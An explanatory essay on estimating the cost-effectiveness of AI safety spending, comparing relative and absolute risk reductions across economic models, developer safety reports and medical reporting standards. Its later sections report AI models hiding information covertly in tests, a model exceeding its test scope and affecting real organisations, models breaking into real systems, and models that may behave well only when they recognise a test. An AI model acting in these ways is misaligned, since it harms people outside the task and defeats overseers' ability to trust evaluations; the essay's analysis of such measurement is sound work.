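
A government or donor deciding whether to pay for a reduction in AI risk also needs to know what it costs. Published estimates differ by factors of thousands. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how much spending can achieve, but some of it depends on whether the estimate starts from a relative or an absolute reduction.

### How much a country should spend

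In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values reducing AI risk much as US agencies value road safety. The agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so lowering one person's chance of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

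In the model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c. A single catastrophe may then kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β is a discount for having to wait for it, and δ(x) is the risk that remains after the spending:

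δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, which Jones sets at 1% for the decade, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, which he sets at 50%. The last parameter, α, is the effectiveness of the spending. Jones sets it so that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains, and so on.

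The input is therefore relative, since the same spending removes the same share of the risk whatever the baseline. The table shows the share of GDP that Jones recommends spending each year and the effect of that spending.

| Case | Share of GDP per year | Risk before and after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 1% → 0.67% | 0.33 points | 33% |
| Half the baseline risk | 8.3% | 0.5% → 0.39% | 0.11 points | 22% |
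| Twice the baseline risk | 23.2% | 2% → 1.20% | 0.80 points | 40% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 1% → 0.93% | 0.07 points | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 1% → 0.93% | 0.07 points | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1% → 0.57% | 0.43 points | 43% |

Raising the baseline risk from 0.5% to 2% almost triples the recommended spending. Recommended spending falls if safety work is much less effective, because each dollar reduces risk by less, and also if it is much more effective, because less of it is needed.

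Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the baseline from 0% to 2% and the other inputs over wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

These recommendations look far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

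The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, so it overstates the cost-effectiveness of safety spending by a factor of ten. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the baseline is above about 2.4%, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP when the baseline is 10%.

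The corrected model's recommendation depends heavily on the assumed price of reducing risk, and a year's GDP is far too much to pay for removing a quarter of a percentage point. If 1% of a year's GDP were enough to halve the removable risk, the model would recommend spending about 0.5% of GDP a year, or some $170 billion, even at a baseline risk of 1%. The correction therefore doesn't refute Jones's broader claim that the country should spend much more than it does.

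### Counting only people alive today

Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. It counts the benefit of avoiding catastrophe as the remaining life of an average American, aged about 40, so it doesn't require estimates of how long humanity will last or how dangerous later centuries will be. It also leaves out other existential risks, which have little effect on the estimate; Jones suggests that anyone who wants to include them can discount the future slightly more. Adding one future generation the size of the present one, with lives worth twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old, raises the recommended share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

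In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the far future, because the same reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Even the narrower argument assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) uses asteroid deflection to test whether governments act as though they believe this. Chevalier guesses that American work on deflecting asteroids has halved the risk of a devastating strike. In absolute terms, the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years fell by 0.0012 percentage points, at a cost of about $3 billion. Across 340 million people, that comes to about $0.75 million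 per expected life saved, a tenth of the figure Jones would use.

That comparison is rough because it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, which is still low. This may be because people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, but Chevalier also suggests that people struggle to judge tiny probabilities and that countries hope others will pay. All three could also hold down spending on AI safety.

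It is also hard to separate spending on AI safety from decisions about AI itself. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. A rule that delays a dangerous system may cost the government almost nothing but cost the economy a great deal, and a budget for safety research would not include that cost.

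### The price of a basis point

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, thought the post's summary lacked a crucial number, the risk reduction per dollar. People who fund work on existential risk often express this as dollars per basis point. The running programme reduces AI risk from 10% to 9%, which is 100 basis points.

In 2021, users of an online forum discussed how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Their answers ranged from $100 million to more than $70 billion. Nuño Sempere, who gave the highest answer, argues in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) that some people estimated what the reduction is worth, while others estimated how cheaply a funder could buy it. Similarly, good headphones might be worth $6,000 to someone who works better with them, but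 nobody should pay that much if an excellent pair costs $500.

Sempere proposes three thresholds for funders, in work done some years before its publication:

- Fund eagerly at about $5.4 million per basis point or less. This is roughly what funders could afford if they spent all their money, some $3 billion to $15 billion, on bringing existential risk down from between 7% and 30% to zero.
- Use technical AI safety research as a benchmark. Its median cost comes out at about $27 million per basis point, based on guesses about the size of the field and how much it has lowered the risk so far.
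- Refuse anything above about $3 billion per basis point, the price of a vast project in which tens of millions of people work for decades to bring the risk from 100% to zero.

All three use absolute reductions in existential risk, over a period that Sempere describes loosely as something like the next hundred years. The first threshold counts risks from every source. Oddly, someone who thinks the total risk is higher should pay less per basis point, because there is more risk to remove with the same budget. With a fixed budget of $9 billion, someone who puts the total risk at 7% can spend about $13 million per basis point, but someone who puts it at 30% can spend only $3 million.

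The benchmark is very unstable. Its median is $27 million, but its average is $94 billion, presumably because the field's spending achieves almost nothing in a few simulations. SoGive, which commissioned the work, thought the field might have reduced risk by more than Sempere assumed.

The next table converts these figures and the national estimates to the same unit. Jones's assumptions are relative, so calculating a cost per basis point requires a baseline risk. At a baseline of 1%, removing the first basis point costs about $900 billion. At the programme's baseline of 10%, removing one percentage point costs about a third of annual US GDP.

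| Basis for the figure | Per basis point | For a fall from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere: fund eagerly | $5.4 million | $540 million |
| Sempere: AI safety benchmark (median) | $27 million | $2.7 billion |
| Sempere: refuse above this | $3 billion | $300 billion |
| US asteroid defence, from Chevalier's figures | $25 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Jones's assumed cost, at a 10% baseline | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
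| Value to the US of saving American lives | $340 billion | $34 trillion |

The last row multiplies 340 million Americans by $10 million each and by the reduction in risk. If the programme costs roughly what Sempere's benchmark suggests, its benefits would far exceed its cost to the US government, even counting only Americans alive today. The huge gap between the benchmark and Jones's assumed cost reflects a disagreement about how effective the spending would be, and neither figure is based on measurement.

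### What one researcher achieves

A smaller unit, the microdoom, suits estimates for individual people. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms equal one basis point. With a world population of eight billion, averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 lives. The most effective global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor would have to give them about $40 million to do as much good.

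The simple models that popularised the microdoom assume about 350 people working in AI safety. In one, expanding the field to an ideal size of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each extra person adding less than the one before. The next recruit averts 49 microdooms. If the risk instead falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows to 10,000, each recruit averts about 10 microdooms.

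In a third model, the existing 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31.

These models take an absolute reduction as their input, so they don't need to multiply by a baseline. The dispute about the baseline still affects them, because anyone who puts the risk below 20% can't accept a reduction of 20 percentage points. A reduction of 49 microdooms is a relative reduction of about 1/4,000 if the baseline is 20%, and about 1/16,000 if it is 80%.

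The models also have no stated time period and exclude other risks. A commenter objected that a microdoom refers to total existential risk, so people who agree about the effect on this decade's risk can still disagree about the number of microdooms if they expect different levels of risk later.

These estimates go out of date quickly. By September 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, and using that number in the first model lowers the next recruit's contribution from 49 microdooms to about 16. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel says that each estimate is less useful than its equivalent in global health, partly because AI changes quickly.

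### A relative input with a disputed baseline

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student choosing a career, starts from a relative reduction instead. Hazem assumes that each doubling of all the AI safety research ever done removes 5% of the risk of AI catastrophe. This figure comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and Hazem says nobody has measured it.

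The calculation then multiplies the relative reduction by a baseline of 0.75% and by one person's share of the research. It allows for a career of under four years before AI can do most human work, for the low output of beginners, and for a 70% chance that someone equally good would have filled the job anyway.

Hazem then assumes a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI would end humanity, which limits the number of people at stake to about 90 billion. By this estimate, the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to the best global health charities.

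Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. Hazem then added a correction but left the calculation unchanged.

The result is nearly proportional to the baseline, so the table simply scales it. The middle column shows what one doubling of research achieves.

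| Baseline AI risk | Absolute reduction from a 5% relative cut | Equivalent donations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1.9 basis points | $2.6 million |
| 0.75% (Hazem) | 3.8 basis points | $5.1 million |
| 3% (experts in the same tournament) | 15 basis points | $20 million |
| 10% (running case) | 50 basis points | $68 million |
| 25% (Samotsvety) | 125 basis points | $170 million |

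Everyone in this table accepts the same claim about research, yet the last result is 66 times the first, entirely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A reader who sees only "$5.1 million a year" can't tell how much of it reflects the value of research and how much the baseline. Giving the 5% and the 0.75% separately, as Hazem's calculator does, lets readers replace whichever one they reject.

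Hazem's published result implies that the whole career averts only about 0.03 to 0.04 microdooms, roughly a thousandth of the 49 in the earlier model. Correcting the baseline to 25% raises the estimate to about one microdoom. The remaining gap comes mostly from Hazem's more cautious assumptions about how much a beginner adds.

People should hesitate to act on estimates with inputs this uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should adjust such estimates heavily towards what they would expect of a typical charity, because most of the inputs are guesses. The adjustment should be largest for the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be overestimates.

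### The chance of making things worse

Hazem's model assumes that safety research either helps or does nothing. In reply, Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part is making sure the effect is positive at all, since useless work still takes attention away from better work. Another commenter thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Hazem suggested a simple adjustment for possible harm. If each doubling of research has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, the expected cut is 8%.

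In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. It runs 150,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In most simulations an existential risk project makes no difference, but in some it prevents extinction, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

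The model takes a relative measure as input, the proportion of the yearly risk that a project removes. In the model, this effect lasts for a few decades. Users can also enter estimates of extinction risk in later periods, to account for the chance that humanity survives AI but goes extinct from another cause. By default, the model counts nothing beyond a thousand years.

Under the model's placeholder settings, a very large AI project had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, it had a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm would be 30% as large as the benefit.

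Suppose success would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. The project then has a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 0.8% chance of raising it by 0.3 points, for an expected reduction of about 1.6 basis points. A funder who says the project "could cut AI risk by a tenth" is correct, but that outcome probably won't happen.

When users extend the simulated future far beyond a thousand years, the average result changes between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of simulations. A few simulations in which humanity spreads across the galaxy, or in which the project prevents it from doing so, outweigh all the rest. Most of the risk-averse methods for weighing these outcomes gave AI projects a negative value, because they put extra weight on cases where the project does harm.

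Quoting the model's results without saying whether they are relative or absolute can lead to large errors. According to Sempere, the default settings imply "a 0.6% reduction in existential risk" for $8 billion to $20 billion, or $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But an absolute reduction of 0.6% is 60 basis points, which would cost $133 million to $333 million each. If the 0.6% is relative, as the model's method suggests, it removes only 6 basis points from a 10% risk, and each costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The cost per basis point is therefore either about 80 or about 800 times Sempere's figure.

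In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among several charitable funds, including one for AI safety. The model scores the funds that work on catastrophes by the expected years of life they save. It splits each score by six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and by eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm.

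Life-years are an absolute measure that lets donors compare AI safety with malaria nets. Donors who care less about the distant future can give later periods less weight. But donors who disagree with the assumed baseline risk of AI catastrophe cannot correct for it from the life-years alone.

### A high risk and a small chance of averting it

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that both sides are wrong in the debate over whether AI safety work is a "Pascal's mugging", a situation in which someone gives up something valuable for a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit. Some people dismiss the work on those grounds. Others reply that it can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is high.

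Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. The stranger replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. That is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that paying would change the outcome is still tiny.

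The 50% is a baseline risk, and the chance of making the difference is an absolute risk reduction. A high baseline means that the absolute reduction could be large, but doesn't show that it is large. The running programme has a one in a hundred chance of making the difference, which is not tiny.

For individuals, Thornley thinks the chance is "high, or at least high enough". The future of AI is still unsettled, and almost anyone is within about four steps of a president or the head of an AI company, so they can influence such a person indirectly. This shows that the chance is far higher than the stranger in the alley's, but it does little to show how large the chance is, because hundreds of millions of other people are just as well connected.

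Estimates of the risk reduction per researcher vary widely. A researcher who averts 49 microdooms has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, which is higher than a person's lifetime odds of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). Hazem's original figures imply a chance of about 1 in 30 million, and the corrected baseline implies about 1 in a million.

One critic objected that even if such odds justify an easy precaution, like wearing a seat belt, they may not justify devoting a career to the problem. The critic also rejected the comparison with cancer research, where scientists make useful breakthroughs every year and can tell when they have. Another critic pointed out that work with a small chance of averting catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one, and Thornley agreed that people should take both into account.

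Another reply was that people who cite the high risk are usually discussing what society should do. They assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk if they tried, and if so, a high baseline does imply a large achievable reduction. Thornley accepted this for the world as a whole or the US government, but thought the assumption far too doubtful for one person.

Adding up small contributions can reconcile the two views. Suppose the programme costs $1 billion and a million people give $1,000 each. If each gift contributes equally, every donor has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which looks like a Pascal's mugging. Together they have a 1 in 100 chance, and at $12.50 per expected life saved they should be glad to fund the programme. If they all followed a rule of refusing when their own chance was too small, none of them would give, and a programme they all want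 would go unfunded. This defence fails if the programme as a whole has almost no effect, since a million people could also pool their money to pay Pascal's mugger.

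## Failure rates and risk levels reported by AI developers

Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety rest mostly on guesses about how much the work lowers the risk. AI developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a set of tests before and after they add a safeguard. These rates capture only part of the risk, but they are the field's closest equivalent to drug trial results.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from the user. In one model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from about 13% to 0.4%. People often describe this as a thirtyfold reduction, and in absolute terms it is a drop of about 12.6 percentage points.

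OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model that year to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the old and new versions on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. OpenAI reports the share of replies that met its standards, which rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The table converts these shares to failure rates and adds the test of covert actions. The last column is the equivalent of the number needed to treat.

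| Test | Failures before and after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Test cases per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% → 8% | 65 points | 89% | 1.5 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% | 47 points | 94% | 2.1 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 14 points | 61% | 7.1 |
| Covert actions | 13% → 0.4% | 12.6 points | 97% | 7.9 |

The training against covert actions achieved the largest relative reduction in the table and the smallest absolute one.

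### Tests and real use

OpenAI's headline figure for the ChatGPT update was its estimate that failing replies had become 65% to 80% less common in real conversations. The company didn't give the starting rate for those conversations, so readers can't work out the absolute reduction.

For psychosis and mania alone, OpenAI's figures imply three different relative reductions. The failure rate fell by 89% in the automated tests and by 65% in real use, both relative to the version of GPT-5 released that August. Clinicians who graded replies to 677 difficult conversations found 39% fewer bad replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

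Doctors usually assume that a relative reduction seen in a trial will also apply to their own patients. In OpenAI's figures, the relative reduction in tests closely matched the reduction in real use in only one of three areas. For self-harm and suicide, the reduction was 61% in tests and 65% in use, but for emotional reliance it was 94% in tests and about 80% in use. For psychosis and mania, the odds ratio would have been a less accurate predictor than the relative reduction. If failures were rare in real use, the odds ratio from the tests would predict a reduction of about 97%, but OpenAI observed 65%.

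Part of the gap could come from measurement errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms when it looks for rare events. Suppose the true failure rate in real use fell from 2% to 0.2%, a relative reduction of 90%, but the grading system wrongly failed 1% of good replies. The measured rate would then fall from about 3% to 1.2%, a reduction of only 60%.

The starting rates differ because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. This is sensible, since a test that the model nearly always passes can't show much improvement. But OpenAI warns that its test error rates don't represent average use, so 73% was not the failure rate for ordinary users.

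In a test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The test conditions differed from ordinary use, so this rate should not be expected in ordinary sessions.

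Anthropic has also published figures that give a far lower rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of 1 in 47,000, and the fourth in a batch that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe, a rate of 1 in 120 million.

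The wider search makes misbehaviour look about 2,500 times rarer, although the models behaved no differently. Most of the added transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to break into anything. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely, and using those as the denominator gives a rate of 1 in 2.3 million. To report a fall in the failure rate, a developer would need to count the same kind of transcript both times.

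### Rare failures among many users

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*).

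The share of them who received a failing reply is unknown, so the table uses three possible starting rates. The first two are invented, and the third is the failure rate in OpenAI's tests. Each then falls by 65%.

| Share who got a failing reply before the update | People per week, before and after | Failures prevented per week | As a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 → 4,200 | 7,800 | 1 in 100,000 |
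| 10% | 120,000 → 42,000 | 78,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 23% | 276,000 → 96,600 | 179,400 | 1 in 4,500 |

In every row, a reader could make the update sound trivial by quoting the last column or very important by quoting the one before it. The count is the better guide to how much good the update did, because each of these failures affects somebody in serious distress. The count also depends on how many people use the product. If the number of users nearly tripled, as many people as before would get failing replies each week, even with a 65% lower failure rate.

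A model that passes every test may also fail many times in use. If it passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 10,000 tests, that is 3 in 10,000, so a product that faced the same situation a million times a day could fail about 300 times a day.

### From a failure rate to the chance of a catastrophe

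Suppose that over the century AI models get n chances to start a catastrophe. On each one, a model misbehaves with probability q, and the misbehaviour leads to catastrophe with probability h. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − qh)ⁿ.

One training method reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. If it reduced q by the same proportion and nothing else changed, a risk of 10% would fall to about 0.3%.

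Hardly anyone believes this, partly because the training affects only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. If a tenth of the risk comes from covert actions like those in the tests, removing 97% of that tenth lowers the total from 10% to about 9%. A thirtyfold improvement in a test could therefore reduce the total risk by as much as the AI programme in the running example, or by much less, since nobody has measured what share of the risk comes from such actions.

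The measured fall may also be larger than the real one, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Suppose training lowers the true rate of covert actions from 13% to 4%, but the trained model recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those. The developer would measure a rate of 0.4% and report a 97% reduction, when the real reduction was 69%.

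METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

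Risk can rise even when there is a real fall in q, because n and h also change. In April 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as its best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin", but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests), explains that the model misbehaves less often but can do more harm when it does. For example, the risk doubles if a new model misbehaves a tenth as often, but people give it five times as many risky tasks and each failure is four times as likely to end in catastrophe.

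Failure rates do not always fall from one model to the next. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from the second half of 2026, calls the model a "slight regression" from an earlier one on overall misaligned behaviour. But it was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model. Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as safer therefore depends on which failures a reader cares about. Comparisons between models are also weaker evidence about a safety measure than a trial would be, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

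Specialists disagree about whether a model's average behaviour has much to do with the risk of catastrophe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani suggests that the risk would exceed 10% even if every AI system did roughly what people intended on the vast majority of inputs, because of what it might do on the others. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though rare lapses could make such systems more likely. If Subramani is right, a developer could halve the overall failure rate without reducing the rare failures that could cause a catastrophe. Broad tests would be more informative if Cotton-Barratt is right, provided that systems with such goals don't hide them from testers.

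### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether to release a model often depend on its marginal risk, which is the total risk with the model minus the total risk without it. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 9.5% without a model and 10% with it, the model's marginal risk is half a percentage point.

If safeguards remove 80% of that half point, the total risk falls from 10% to 9.6%. The developer can truthfully write that its safeguards cut the risk from its model by 80%, even though they cut the total risk by only 4%.

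A model's marginal risk can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose terrorists could build a weapon with help from any one of three companies' models, and this adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, because the other two would still be available. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, but withdrawing all three would lower the total risk by three points. The first of these models to be released had a marginal risk of three points until a rival released a comparable one.

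A company deciding alone whether to release a model has some reason to consider marginal risk if its decision won't influence other companies. A government that can set rules for all companies should consider total risk.

### Low risk without a large reduction

Some developers also publish an overall judgement of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk of catastrophe from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. This rating covers only Anthropic's models as of July 2026, so it is compatible with a 10% risk this century from all companies and all future models.

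Anthropic's previous rating, in February, was "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or a hundredfold. Some of the increase may reflect better information about a risk that already existed in February, since one of the incidents happened in January. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, mentions that Anthropic similarly revised its view of some chemical and biological risks after finding that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months. Testing that safeguard only while it was running would have overstated the protection it gave.

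METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

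A low risk after safety work therefore doesn't show that the work achieved much, just as a healthy patient's low risk of a heart attack doesn't show that statins work. Suppose the risk from a model is the chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Limited model | Well-controlled model | Limited model's successor |
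|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Would try | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Safeguards would fail | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Absolute reduction from safeguards | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 10 points |

The first two models are equally safe today, and a developer could rate either "low". The safeguards on the limited model remove only a tenth of a percentage point of risk, because there is little to remove. If its developer then builds a much more capable model and changes nothing else, the risk rises a hundredfold. The same safeguards now remove ten percentage points but leave another ten.

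METR's judgement also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, and considered one possible problem unlikely partly because the model wasn't capable enough. In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. This happened in a test, not in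 public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's reasoning, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the rating could quickly go out of date. Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it, but was less confident than before. METR examined the question with much more access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

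## Reporting standards in medicine and a standard for AI risk

AI developers can mostly choose how to report a fall in risk, as medical researchers and drug companies once could. Medicine now has rules about this, because readers who see only one kind of figure can make bad decisions, and because anyone selling a treatment has a reason to pick the figure that makes it look better. Cochrane also argues that relative figures alone don't allow a fair comparison of a treatment's benefits with its harms.

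### The pill scare of 1995

In October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots that older pills did. These clots usually form in the leg veins but can kill if they reach the lungs. The government posted letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists on 18 October and made the warning public the next day.

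Hansard (1996), the record of proceedings in Parliament, gives official estimates of about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. The relative increase was therefore 100%, while the absolute increase was 15 in 100,000, or about one extra case a year for every 7,000 women.

*Knowing Your Chances* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues) gives an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the year after the warning, and about one additional birth for each of them. *Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) looked for a sudden change around the date of the warning, which is better evidence that the warning was the cause than a rise from one year to the next. It found that conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by about 9%, with most of the effect among women under 25 of lower socioeconomic status.

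Martin, Hilton and Kerry examined prescriptions at 100 general practices for *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* and found that the number of women on the pill barely changed, because most of those affected switched to another type. But The Independent reported an official study suggesting that one in 20 users may have stopped. About three million women in the UK were taking the pill, so that would be 150,000 women, easily enough to account for the extra pregnancies.

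The relative figure probably made the scare worse, but other things went wrong too. Many doctors learned about the warning from the news and could not advise patients who called. Ministers tried to put the risk in context by pointing out that the newer pills carried only about half the clot risk of pregnancy, and they told women to keep taking the pills until they had seen a doctor (Hansard, 1995). Nobody can say how women would have reacted to "one extra case in 7,000", since no group heard only that figure.

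The choice of comparison also mattered. In a debate the following June, the MP Simon Hughes argued that the news was actually good (Hansard, 1996). Doctors had generally assumed a risk of about 30 clots per 100,000 for all contraceptive pills. The new studies left that figure unchanged for the newer pills and halved it for the older ones. A woman taking a newer pill who knew these numbers would have seen that it was no more dangerous than her doctor had believed, although a safer one was available.

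The warning also prevented some clots. Stewart-Brown and Pyper (1996), in *CSM should rethink its approach for such announcements*, cite an estimate that the committee prevented 80 clots and one death by not waiting for all the studies to be published. Gigerenzer and colleagues find it ironic that pregnancy and abortion carry a higher risk of clots than the newer pills did. The risk to each woman is higher, but at roughly 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies, 26,000 extra pregnancies would cause only about 16 clots. Comparing clot rates leaves out the main harm, which was the unwanted pregnancies themselves.

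### What medical papers leave out

Medical journal articles often leave out the absolute risks that readers need. Alonso-Coello and colleagues describe an audit of leading general journals in which 68% of abstracts gave no absolute risks. About half of those papers gave them elsewhere, so roughly a third of all the papers never gave them.

*Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* covers 334 abstracts from five leading journals in 2016. Half of them (169) reported only a relative measure, 92 reported only an absolute one, and eight reported both. The remaining 65 gave the raw results for each group, from which a reader can calculate either measure. Counting these, 22% of the abstracts gave both measures or enough information to work them out.

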